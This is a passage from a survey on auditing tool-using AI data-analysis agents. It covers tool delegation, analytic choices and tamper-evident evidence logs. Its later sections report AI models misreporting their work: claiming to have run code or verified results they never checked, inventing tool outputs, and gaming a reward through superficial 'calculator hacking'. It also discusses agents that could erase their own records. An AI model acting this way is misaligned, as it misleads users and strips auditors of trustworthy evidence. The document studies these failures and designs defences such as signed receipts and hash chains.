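| Overall | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Liu and colleagues give GPT-4o an overall score of 0.52, which puts TS-Agent clearly ahead, but Yin and colleagues report 0.61. Neither score is quite comparable with TS-Agent's. Yin and colleagues' Base scores in this table cover only multiple-choice questions, while more than half of the questions in that subset require a numerical answer. TS-Agent's subset scores average to 0.60 only if Base is weighted by all 700 of its questions. If only the multiple-choice questions counted, the average would be about 0.68. The subset scores are therefore more informative, and they show that TS-Agent has a real advantage over GPT-4o on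 InWild and Match.

TS-Agent's worst result is its score on Base. The mismatch in question types doesn't explain it, because ChatTS scored almost the same on the numerical questions (0.37) as on the others. Without any tools, GPT-4o mini, the model inside TS-Agent, scored 0.36 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.33 on the numerical ones. The agent did worse on simple features than its own model does alone, unless Liu and colleagues marked numerical answers more strictly than Yin and colleagues, who allowed an error of 10%.

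Tools can help with the Base questions. *T-SMART* (Delgado, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a simpler system than TS-Agent, answered 72.7% of them correctly. It used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 44.7% without tools. T-SMART scored 48.3% on InWild and 32.9% on Align, much lower than TS-Agent. Many questions in those two sets can't be answered with a calculation that T-SMART's tools can perform.

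### Which parts produce the gains

The April revision includes ablation tests, in which Liu and colleagues remove either the critic or the final verification and measure the effect on accuracy and the number of steps.

The two checks affect the number of steps differently. The gate can only make a run longer, because the agent has to do more work each time the gate rejects an answer. The critic can make a run longer by requiring more evidence, or shorter by correcting a bad choice of tool early. Extra steps also give a reviewer more to read, so a check could improve accuracy and still make the answer slower to audit.

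Delgado and colleagues point out that these ablations don't separate the effects of the loop and the tools. T-SMART provides a partial comparison because it has tools but no loop. Its model chooses one group of calculations, ordinary software runs them, and the model answers from the results. The TimeSeriesExam scores below all use GPT-4o mini.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Model without tools | 0.413 |
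| T-SMART, one pass with tools | 0.548 |
| TS-Agent | 0.602 |

A single pass with tools scored 13.5 percentage points higher than the bare model, and TS-Agent scored 5.4 points higher still. Delgado and colleagues warn against attributing those 5.4 points to the loop, because the two systems also differ in their tools and harness. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because it depends on how TS-Agent's five categories are weighted. Equal weights give a score of 0.602, while weighting by number of questions gives about 0.64, which would widen the gap to about nine points. Even then the comparison is inexact, because TS-Agent answered the original 763 questions and T-SMART answered a set of 746.

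Delgado and colleagues also added three correction loops to T-SMART with Gemini, to see whether gathering more evidence after the first pass would help. Two never activated, and the third ran on 120 of the 746 questions, correcting six answers and introducing eight new errors. They consider this result inconclusive because the test could have detected only a large effect. The loops were also more limited than TS-Agent's critic, which can comment on every step. Still, the comparison so far supports the tools much more strongly than it supports anything built around them.

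### Whether the answers are easier to audit

None of these results shows whether a person could use the log to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is a common problem in this field. In their survey of time-series agents, Chen and colleagues say researchers rely mainly on task metrics, "leaving workflow quality undermeasured", and they call for benchmarks that also assess intermediate decisions, tool use and validation.

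The baselines have no tools, so a reviewer who found TS-Agent easier to audit might be benefiting only from its recorded calculations. Liu and colleagues also never ablate the log, the component their auditability claim depends on most. Removing it from the agent's context and measuring accuracy would test only its value as the agent's memory. To test its value to reviewers, researchers would have to let the agent run normally, then give the log to some reviewers but not others.

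Liu and colleagues' strongest claim for the gate is that final outputs are "justified solely by verifiable predicates". The design doesn't guarantee this. The rules may require the wrong predicates, and an answer may contain claims the rules don't cover. Even when every predicate is correct, the model makes the final inference, such as the step from lower mean output to cloudy weather.

The design has limited but useful benefits for auditing. A reviewer can rerun the programs that produced the numerical results if the data, code and arguments have been kept. Claims about the data that have no logged result stand out, because the model had no other way to see the series. Failed attempts stay in the trace, so a reader of the cloudy-weeks example can see that the agent first tried an anomaly detector and then abandoned it. When the agent can't gather the required evidence, it reports what is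 missing.

A record of the original run is especially valuable when the model is as inconsistent as GPT-4o mini. Delgado and colleagues repeated identical runs of T-SMART with that model, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the model chose a different group of calculations for about 40% of the questions. If TS-Agent varies as much, only the original run's log and trace can show how the agent reached its answer.

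## Handing calculations to tools

Tools make it much easier for someone else to recompute the numbers, which is the first of the six conditions. They do very little to ensure that the analysis suits the question, the second condition, because the model still chooses what to calculate.

### Why models miscalculate in text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text that may contain one digit or several. When it writes out a sum, it predicts which digits are likely to come next, whereas a calculator applies a rule that works for any two numbers. *TS-Reasoner* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes numerical errors to the distortion caused by splitting numbers into tokens, and to models learning to predict tokens rather than estimate quantities. *TimeART* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also attributes wrong statistics and unreliable forecasts, which it calls "numerical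 hallucination", to tokens, and reports that long series and complex questions cause further problems. To find the mean of a year of hourly readings in text, a model would have to add 8,760 numbers correctly.

Models have become much better at short calculations. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems, including division, logarithms and powers, and asked for answers to three decimal places. Without tools, the models averaged 85.3% correct, ranging from 65.6% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 94.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Reasoning before answering helped a great deal, with the larger Qwen3 model scoring 68.8% in its ordinary version and 91.1% in its reasoning version. Most of the 14 were small or inexpensive, so the leading models probably make fewer mistakes.

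A current model will almost certainly get the manager's 12.3% right without a tool. A tool is still worth using for such a short calculation because a second person can rerun it. Accuracy becomes a stronger reason as the calculation gets longer. If a model gets each operation right 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 operations without a mistake only 29% of the time.

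### From generated programs to tool libraries

Two methods from 2022 and 2023, PAL (program-aided language models) and Program of Thoughts, had the model write a program and left the calculation to an interpreter. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) credits them with introducing this kind of tool use.

TS-Reasoner replaces most of this free-form code with a library of 57 operators. Some run forecasting or anomaly-detection models, some calculate statistics, and some fetch outside data such as weather records. One operator has a language model write new code when the library lacks an operator the task needs. GPT-4o receives the question, descriptions of the operators and a few worked examples, then writes a complete plan for ordinary software to run.

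In one example, the user wants to know which of 282 hours had extreme temperatures and supplies some normal readings for comparison. The plan has four lines. The first scores the normal readings for how unusual they are, and the second uses those scores to set a threshold. The third scores the 282 hours, and the fourth marks every hour that scores above the threshold. If a plan fails to run, GPT-4o gets the error message and writes a new one.

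TimeART has 21 tools and chooses them one at a time in a ReAct loop. Each tool does one basic job, so the model has to combine several to answer a complex question. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 100,000 examples of tool use that GPT-4o generated. They kept an example only if its final answer agreed with the reference answer and three other models each approved a randomly chosen piece of the reasoning. On two-week temperature forecasts, the resulting system had a mean absolute error of 1.78, compared with 4.49 for GPT-4o without the tools.

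Much of that improvement may come from TimeART's forecasting tool, which is itself a small neural network. A reviewer can run it again and get the same forecast, but that shows only that the agent reported the tool's output accurately. To judge whether to trust the forecast, the reviewer would need to know how accurate the tool's past forecasts were.

### What a reviewer has to inspect

These systems differ in whether the tools exist before the question is asked and whether the agent plans the whole analysis before seeing any results. Both differences affect a reviewer's work.

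| Design | What a reviewer must inspect |
|---|---|
| Fixed library | The code and tests of each tool, once; then the choice of tool and the arguments in each call |
| Code written afresh | The whole program, every time |
| Plan made in advance | The plan, ideally before it runs, and every later revision |
| Step-by-step choice | Each choice, together with the results the model had already seen |

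Coelho, Li and Tee (2025), in *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?*, argue for having models assemble solutions from libraries of predefined components. They place this approach between software with fixed functions and models that can write any code. Unrestricted code, in their view, brings security holes and unpredictable behaviour. They write their components in Prolog, a language of facts and rules, partly to avoid side effects, which make it hard to follow how information moves through a program.

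Reviewing newly written code can take a lot of work. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) extracted 3,946 analytic decisions, about 18 per analysis, from 223 analyses of one dataset, nearly all done by AI agents. If an agent instead calls a library tool that someone has already approved, the reviewer has far fewer decisions to check.

But fresh code has the advantage of showing its formula. A reviewer can see from "(462.7 - 412.0) / 412.0" what the program divided by, but if they see only "percentage change", they have to trust the tool's description or look up its code.

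Libraries also lack operations that some tasks need. When Ye and colleagues removed the operator that writes new code, TS-Reasoner's success rate on a set of electricity forecasts fell from 92.5% to 65.0%. Most of the loss came from forecasts with a limit on how fast the load could change, where success fell from 85% to 15%. When they removed the specialised operators instead and let GPT-4o write all its own code, the success rate was 73.8% and the average forecasting error rose from 10.3% to 22.2%.

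The library did better in that second comparison partly because its operators can fetch weather data. Without those operators, TS-Reasoner's error was 15.0%. Still, the two tests together support using a tested library and writing new code for whatever it lacks. A reviewer could then spend most of their time on the new code.

A model that plans its analysis in advance can't choose a method based on the result. An agent that chooses step by step can respond to what it finds, as TS-Agent did when its anomaly detector missed the cloudy weeks, but it can also keep trying methods until it gets a favorable result. TS-Reasoner plans in advance but rewrites plans that fail, and when it receives feedback on forecast quality, it tries several forecasting models and keeps the best. A reviewer would want to see the plans and forecasts it abandoned.

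Ye and colleagues' results don't show which approach is more accurate. Their ReAct agent succeeded on only 58.7% of the electricity forecasts, but they attribute its many execution errors to a lack of the error feedback that TS-Reasoner received.

### The same models with and without a Python tool

*VeriGraph* has one of the more useful comparisons for judging tools because it tests the same models with and without Python. Models without Python receive the data files as input and answer directly, while models with Python work in a ReAct loop. Its benchmarks include DABench, which has 257 questions about one data file each; DSBench, which has 466 tasks with several tables and long contexts; and TableBench, which has about 700 questions about single tables. In a fourth benchmark, DAB-Step Research, models write reports based on tables and documents, and another model scores the reports out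 of 5.

| Model | DABench, without → with | DSBench, without → with | TableBench, without → with | Report content, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.46 → 80.93 | 14.72 → 44.48 | 66.63 → 67.70 | 4.61 → 3.26 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32.30 → 86.77 | 25.77 → 44.79 | 72.61 → 62.52 | 4.80 → 4.55 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 36.58 → 89.49 | 30.67 → 53.07 | 74.04 → 74.40 | 4.68 → 3.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.57 → 84.82 | 29.75 → 56.44 | 69.98 → 67.34 | 4.65 → 3.81 |
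| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.46 → 83.66 | 26.69 → 47.24 | 69.38 → 63.52 | 4.49 → 3.09 |

Every model improved by more than 50 points on DABench and by roughly 19 to 30 points on DSBench. On TableBench, GPT-5.2's and Opus's scores barely changed, and the other three models got worse. Sonnet's score on TableBench's numerical questions fell from 85.4 to 72.1, so access to Python can make a model worse at calculations it handles well without help.

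This is probably because a model can read a small table in full and calculate from it directly, but can't do so reliably with a large file. If so, the gains on DABench come from better access to the data as well as from exact arithmetic, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

The drop in report scores is harder to explain. *VeriGraph* attributes it to style, arguing that the judge prefers free-flowing prose and penalises structured output, and that the agents' evidence is no worse. This is reasonable for the paper's own system, which assembles its reports from a graph of evidence, but less convincing for the ordinary ReAct agents in the table. Their content scores fell along with their format scores, and Sonnet's scores fell only slightly, although it worked in the same kind of loop. The agents may have put less into their reports after spending their effort on code. To test this,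 each model could rewrite the agent's findings as prose, and the judge could score the new reports.

### What delegation secures

When an agent hands a calculation to a deterministic tool, the same data, tool version and arguments will give the same number. This makes each call reproducible, but not necessarily the whole analysis.

A model may choose different calculations each time, as the repeated runs of T-SMART showed, and code-writing models vary too. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one data-analysis task and found different outputs even between runs with identical settings. Those models wrote their code in a single attempt, so agents that can see errors and retry may vary more or less.

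The guarantee also doesn't mean the tool is right. A faulty tool returns the same wrong number every time, and agents often fail to notice. Yang and colleagues tested this by secretly altering the output of a code tool. They multiplied or divided each number by 1 + *p*/100, with *p* between 1 and 100, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. With *p* = 10, the manager's 12.3% would become 13.5% or 11.2%.

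On average, the models put the altered number in their final answer 35.5% of the time. The rate was almost as high, 33.5%, on problems they had answered correctly without a tool. Even when the number was off by a factor of 2 to 101, they used it 24.5% of the time. On the smaller errors, the rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models were much more likely to accept an altered number from a tool than the same number from a user.

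These rates may not apply to the strongest models, but in a version of the test that used web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible false results about half the time. Reasoning traces also show that some agents questioned a tool's result and even wrote down the correct value, then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

A silent tool error is hard for an auditor to detect because the agent's answer will agree with the log. If a percentage tool wrongly returned 13.5, the log would contain 13.5 and the agent would report 13.5%, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. The auditor would have to repeat the calculation with different software.

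There are good replies to this objection. Trusting a tool is usually sensible. On tasks that combined retrieval with calculation, agents scored more than 98% when the tools worked, and between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results. The log also makes the fault easier to find, since a reviewer can rerun a recorded call but can't rerun a calculation the model did internally. Agents often made extra calls when results were wrong, so a reviewer could treat repeated calls as a warning sign. Yang and colleagues also found that telling agents to verify results made them adopt false results less often, with little loss of accuracy when the tools were working.

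### A correct calculation of the wrong quantity

Suppose this year's total of 462.7 includes 20.0 of sales that have since been refunded, while last year's total excludes refunds. On a comparable basis, revenue grew from 412.0 to 442.7, or 7.5%. The manager's figure is therefore almost five percentage points too high, even though the percentage tool worked correctly, every entry in the log is accurate, and anyone who reruns the call will get 12.306.

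This is the main objection to treating recomputable numbers as auditable conclusions. The refunds are a simple mistake, but in many analyses several defensible choices give different answers. In a classic 2018 study, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts that 20 teams found a significant bias and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

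Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents that could run code. They used three datasets, including the football one, and four models, for 4,946 runs in total. The conclusions varied widely, even though the researchers told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. On a question about television news and political views, valid analyses differed even on whether the effect was positive or negative.

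Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, describe a case much like the refunds. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. The agents calculated correctly but defined "volume" differently. Those that measured it in dollars found typical growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a typical decline of 4.6% a year. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation between agents, and agents that made the same choice agreed almost exactly.

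#### Whether the choice can be steered

Someone who wants a particular answer can exploit this freedom. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents a sceptical prompt and encouraged others to look for supporting results. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

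Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an agent a belief can be enough to change its conclusions. They gave agents opposing views on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The groups still disagreed when given data scrambled to remove any real relationship.

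The two studies may differ because of how much their agents searched. In Miao and colleagues' study, groups of agents assigned opposing beliefs had nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and the agents then widened the gap by choosing results that matched their assigned beliefs. This is good evidence for planning an analysis in advance, because the bias entered through choices the agents made after seeing results.

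#### Whether the records exposed the choices

Reviewers had trouble seeing any of this in summaries. Miao and colleagues showed reviewers the outcome, sample, controls and statistical method of each reported analysis, about as much detail as a published paper gives. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses, and its pass rates did not differ significantly between the opposing sides. In a smaller sample, at least two of three human experts passed 78%. The full logs were much more informative because they contained all 100 models and the order in which the agent tried them.

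Full records also helped Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor, which read every tool call and intermediate result. In pilot runs, some agents had invented their results and others had recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor could check reported numbers against the code's output. It rejected more than half of the runs by agents told to look for supporting evidence, and just over a fifth of the others. Rejecting these runs narrowed the spread of conclusions but didn't remove it, because many of the conflicting analyses were sound.

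Balaji and colleagues measured how much readers lose if they have the report but not the code. They compared the scripts and reports from 204 of Bertran and colleagues' football runs with 19 analyses by human teams. They could recover about 64% of the decisions in the code from the AI reports alone, and about 53% from the human reports. Between 7% and 9% of decisions had nothing corresponding to them in the report. Among the agents, the choice most closely associated with the final verdict was how they estimated standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of a result, a detail that readers might skip.

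But a record of an agent's choices omits the options it never considered. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated a trend by ordinary regression, while 58% of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions used a method based on relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may explain part of this difference. Similarly, if the agent never looked for refunds, the manager's log contains two totals and a percentage, and only a reviewer who knows the business will think to ask about refunds.

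Asking more agents doesn't solve the problem either. When Gao and Xiao had AI reviewers comment on each analysis, the spread of results hardly changed. When they showed the agents five highly rated reports, the agents converged on some questions, but mainly by copying. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agents may also agree because they run on the same model. Of the 35 OpenAI Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

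#### Running the alternatives

A better response is to run the alternative analyses deliberately. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices for analyzing a published study, a second rejects the invalid ones, a third runs the remaining combinations and a fourth reviews the code. They applied it to ten published papers at a median cost of $56 per paper. The share of valid analyses that supported a paper's conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%. The choices most able to overturn a conclusion were mostly absent from the published text.

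Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among such alternatives. Keep the data fixed, and let *T*(*A*) be the result of an analysis *A* drawn at random from a set of acceptable ones. For a reported result *t*₀, the m-value is

*m* = 2 × min{Pr[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀]}

If 12.3% were the highest of 20 equally reasonable growth figures, *m* would be 2 × 1/20, or 0.1. A low *m* suggests that someone may have picked an extreme result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. The value also depends on which analyses the agents run. If none of them subtracts refunds, 12.3% will look typical.

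Running many alternative analyses can also give false confidence. *NIBench* (2026) tests agents on neuroimaging, including whether they can tell which scientific claims the evidence supports. With access to the data, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both judged 73.1% of claims correctly. Claude made 18 judgements that were too certain and 11 that were too cautious. In one case, it accepted a claim because 94% of its alternative analyses were significant, although its own uncertainty range included zero. The analyses all used the same participants, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked. *NIBench* attributes such errors to how the agents weighed evidence after obtaining reproducible numbers.

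### Whether tools weaken the reasoning

Tools might also make a model's reasoning worse while making its answers better. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this "Tool-Induced Myopia". They tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems that code can help with but not fully solve. In a typical shortcut, a model searches numerically for the smallest value of an expression and reports it without proving that nothing smaller exists.

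With a code tool, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. But when GPT-5 compared the reasoning behind correct answers only, it rated the solutions written without tools better 52.4% of the time. Solutions written with tools also left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2% for those written without. Arithmetic mistakes became less common with tools, while errors of logic and unsupported assumptions generally became more common.

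The average effect is small and doesn't hold for every model. GPT-5 preferred the tool-assisted solutions from o4-mini (50.9%) and Claude Opus 4 (58.6%), and o4-mini also had the largest gain in accuracy, 19.3 points. Reasoning tended to get worse as the number of tool calls increased, but harder problems may lead to both more calls and weaker arguments. The researchers read the most suspicious-looking solutions and found the problem in about 54% of them.

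Other researchers see the same behaviour as a strength. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) classified how a model used code in problems it had solved, and found that it used code to explore more often than just to calculate. For example, it might work out several small cases to find a pattern. Mathematicians do this too, but they still need to prove that the pattern holds.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models benefit from running code or just from thinking in terms of programs. After a model had solved one step with code, the researchers left the program and its output in view but told the model it could no longer run anything. On the next step, it could make a prediction and revise it up to three times. Neither the earlier program nor the chance to revise helped much without execution, so on this task, at least, generating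 more text was not a substitute for running code.

How much a missing explanation matters to an auditor depends on the claim. If the claim is that something grew by 12.3%, the calculation is the whole justification, so a model that skips the explanation leaves out nothing important. A forecast that growth will continue also needs an argument about why the past is a guide to the future. An agent may run 20 calculations correctly and then state the forecast without giving the reviewer that argument to check.

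Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had some success in correcting this. They told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning. The judge preferred the new solutions to the model's usual tool-assisted ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions was more effective. The judge then preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose to 27.6%.

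## The evidence log as a record

Bertran and colleagues' auditor caught agents inventing results because it could compare their reports with the actual calls and outputs. An evidence log allows this kind of check only if it is true and complete, which is the third condition.

### Two accounts of the same run

By the time the agent has answered the manager's question, the harness has logged each tool call, and the model has written a reply that might include "I read both totals from the sales table and calculated the change." Only the log is evidence of what ran, because the model could have written that sentence without calling any tool.

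*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an agent that writes a monthly statement about exceptions in its own work. An auditor who has only this statement can't detect a rewritten history, because "nothing binds the narrative to what happened".

The harness's log has the same weakness if the model can change it. Agents that run code can often edit files on the machine they use, and the log may be one of them. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an October 2026 economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which infrequent random audits can deter violations only under certain conditions, one of which is that the evidence survives the agent's attempts to hide it.

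### Reports of work that never happened

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, documented false accounts of this kind in April 2025 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version of OpenAI's o3 that it tested had no code tool, but its replies often included false claims to have run Python code. One reply described using a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copying the results into the conversation. When users challenged a wrong result, the model often made up more details to defend its account. Transluce suggested that one cause might be that the model's private reasoning is removed from the conversation after each reply, and so is missing when a user asks how the model produced an earlier answer.

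*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often agents with access to tools report a tool's result without running any tool. It tested thirteen models, mostly older ones, with simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather. The rate ranged from 0% of runs for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are lower bounds, since the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

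The harness caused much of the problem. Some models wrote an action and a final answer together instead of waiting for the tool's result. Gurram's harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the action. This accounts for 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool. In the sales example, the transcript would contain a request to the percentage tool followed by "Revenue grew 12.3%." A reader could easily mistake the request for proof of a calculation, but the list of executed calls would be empty. A different interface can help a lot. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and 93.5% with native function calling.

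These fabrications are hard to spot from the answer alone. Gurram had three people label 100 runs by comparing each answer with a description of the task. They accepted eight answers from agents that had run no tool but described a plausible result. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on simple text matching, but 5.6% when a program checked its answers against the executed calls.

More capable models still do this occasionally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes how Claude searched transcripts from a sample of 886 everyday uses inside the company for problems. It found 16 cases in which Mythos 5 had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and three in which it had invented details. In one case, Mythos 5 edited a revenue-reporting workflow and told the user that it had verified the result "end-to-end". It had run only static checks, and the workflow failed as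 soon as the user tried it. In another, it reported a security flaw that it had supposedly found in a test session, but when the user asked whether there was any proof, the session's record contained no events.

A model can also misdescribe what it did with a tool. A bug in GPT-5.1's training rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". A log that recorded only a successful browser call would seem to confirm that a search took place, but one that included the call's arguments would show the arithmetic. The behaviour is also hard to predict before release. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

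Sometimes a tool call is genuine but returns nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up exact values, such as an account balance, in fictional company systems where every lookup failed. In their main test, 14.1% of the replies were dishonest. Nearly all of these either stated a value the tool had not supplied or repeated corrupted text as if it were the value. The rest gave a false reason for withholding the answer.

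Whether replies were dishonest depended mostly on how the tool reported its failure. When it returned an error, none were dishonest. When it reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% were. Sethi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. The dishonest share fell to 0.87%, with 92 of the 688 replies improving and one getting worse. A log should therefore keep the returned value as well as the status, because "OK" beside an unreadable total would look like support for whatever the model wrote next.

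### Signed receipts

Prompts make false accounts less common, but a reviewer still needs a way to catch the remaining ones. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a system called NabaOS that checks the model's reply against signed receipts:

1. The harness runs the tool and creates a receipt. It contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, a count of the results, some extracted facts, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint of some content, and even a small change to the content produces a different one.

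2. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.

3. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. In its reply, it labels each claim as, for example, a direct result or an inference, and cites a receipt.

4. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature, and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

If the model claims to have run a calculation but didn't, it has no valid receipt to cite. Basu inserted errors into 1,200 replies, and the system caught 94.2% of the invented tool calls and 89.1% of the misreported facts. It raised false alarms on 4% of 600 correct replies. It added about 12 milliseconds to each reply, so delay is not much of an obstacle.

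These results need some caution. Basu's overall detection rate is 91%, but the rates for the six types of error average 87%. The two figures should match, because each type had the same number of cases. It is also unclear why the system missed 5.8% of invented calls, since looking up a non-existent receipt should always fail. Errors that a researcher inserts may also be easier to catch than errors that models make on their own.

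The published formula for the signature covers only the identifier, tool name, hashes and time. Someone could therefore change the result count or the extracted facts without invalidating the signature, although Basu says that changing the count would invalidate it. A reviewer would have to find the discrepancy by going back to the raw output. The signing method, HMAC, also uses the same key to sign and to verify, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. The receipts therefore protect an operator from its model but can't prove much to an outside auditor. Public-key signatures would let outsiders verify receipts without being able to create them.

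### What an entry must contain

A receipt can show that a call took place without giving a reviewer enough information to repeat it. For the manager's question, a full version of entry 2 might look like this, with invented versions and dates:

| Field | Entry 2 |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Percentage change, version 1.4 |
| Arguments as run | Old value 412.0, new value 462.7 |
| Data version | Totals from entry 1, which read the sales table as saved on 12 October 2026 |
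| Result | 12.306 |
| Status | Completed without errors |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:12:31 UTC |
| Random seed | None, because the tool makes no random choices |
| Writer | Harness, version 3.2 |

The data version matters because tables change. If the finance department later subtracts the 20.0 of refunds, anyone who repeats the analysis will get 7.5%, and without the saved version they can't tell whether the agent misread the table or the table changed. Tools change too. If a developer rewrote the percentage tool to divide by the average of the two totals, the same arguments would give 11.6%.

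The seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Calculating a growth rate does not require one, but some forecasts and uncertainty ranges depend on random sampling. A reviewer who reruns one of these without the seed will get a slightly different number and may not know whether chance or a mistake caused the difference.

The log must record the arguments the tool received, which may differ from those the model requested. In one experiment, Gurram changed an argument after the model had written it but before the tool ran, for example by replacing London with Manchester. This raised the error rate of the final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 286 answers that changed from right to wrong, at least 152 came from runs in which the model had requested the correct values. An ordinary software bug could have the same effect and would not appear in a log of the model's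 requests.

Current standards don't always require this much detail. Zhao examined a draft on agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. An entry that met this minimum could record that the agent calculated a percentage change but omit the numbers it used.

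Privacy is a reason to log less. Halo-record, an open-source logging package for agents, never stores raw arguments, only a hash and a redacted summary (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*). A reviewer who already has 412.0 and 462.7 could use the hash to confirm that they were the arguments, but couldn't work out the numbers from the hash alone. For the claim to remain auditable, the operator would have to keep the values elsewhere and give reviewers access.

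### Chaining the entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so the hash of entry *i* depends on its own content *e*ᵢ and on everything earlier:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function. Suppose the harness adds a third entry when it releases the answer. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

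| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read totals: 412.0 and 462.7 | None | 5d1a |
| 2 | Percentage change: 12.306 | 5d1a | c87f |
| 3 | Answer released: 12.3% | c87f | 20be |

Now suppose someone changes the result in entry 2 to 15.306. A reviewer can check the chain as follows:

1. The reviewer hashes entry 1 and gets 5d1a, which matches the previous hash in entry 2.

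2. The reviewer hashes the altered entry 2 and gets a new value, such as 91e3.

3. Entry 3 still contains c87f as its previous hash. The mismatch shows that the second entry has changed since the harness wrote the third.

The editor could replace c87f with 91e3 in entry 3, but this would change entry 3's own hash, so the editor would also have to rebuild any later entries.

An operator who controls the whole file can easily change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. A program can do this for thousands of hashes almost instantly, and the new chain will be consistent. The operator can also delete an entry and rebuild the chain without it, or change the last entry, whose hash no later entry records.

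To prevent this, a witness outside the operator's control must periodically store the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness has stored "3 entries, 20be", any rebuilt version of those entries will end in a different hash and fail the check. The operator can still change entries written since the witness last stored a hash. A witness run by the operator gives customers no extra assurance, which is why *Who Audits Whom* says its highest grade of audit "requires a change of principal, not of technology".

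Even a perfect chain with an honest witness only protects logged entries from later changes. It can't show whether a total is correct or reveal a call that the harness never logged.

### What can be missing

A reviewer needs a second record to find entries missing from an agent's log. Zhao recommends checking the log against an independent record that must include every relevant action, and checking that record against the log.

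In the sales example, the database may keep its own list of queries. If it lists three reads of the sales table and the evidence log contains only one, the log is missing two entries. But the percentage tool might run inside the harness, and then no other system would have a record of the calculation. It is therefore easier to check whether the log includes every data read than whether it includes every calculation.

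An evidence log can easily omit failed tool calls. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls. The harness rejected 4,880 of them, and the other 4,715 failed when they ran. A log of only successful calls would omit all of these, and a log of every executed call would still omit about half. Many failures are harmless typing errors, but a series of them can show that an agent was guessing.

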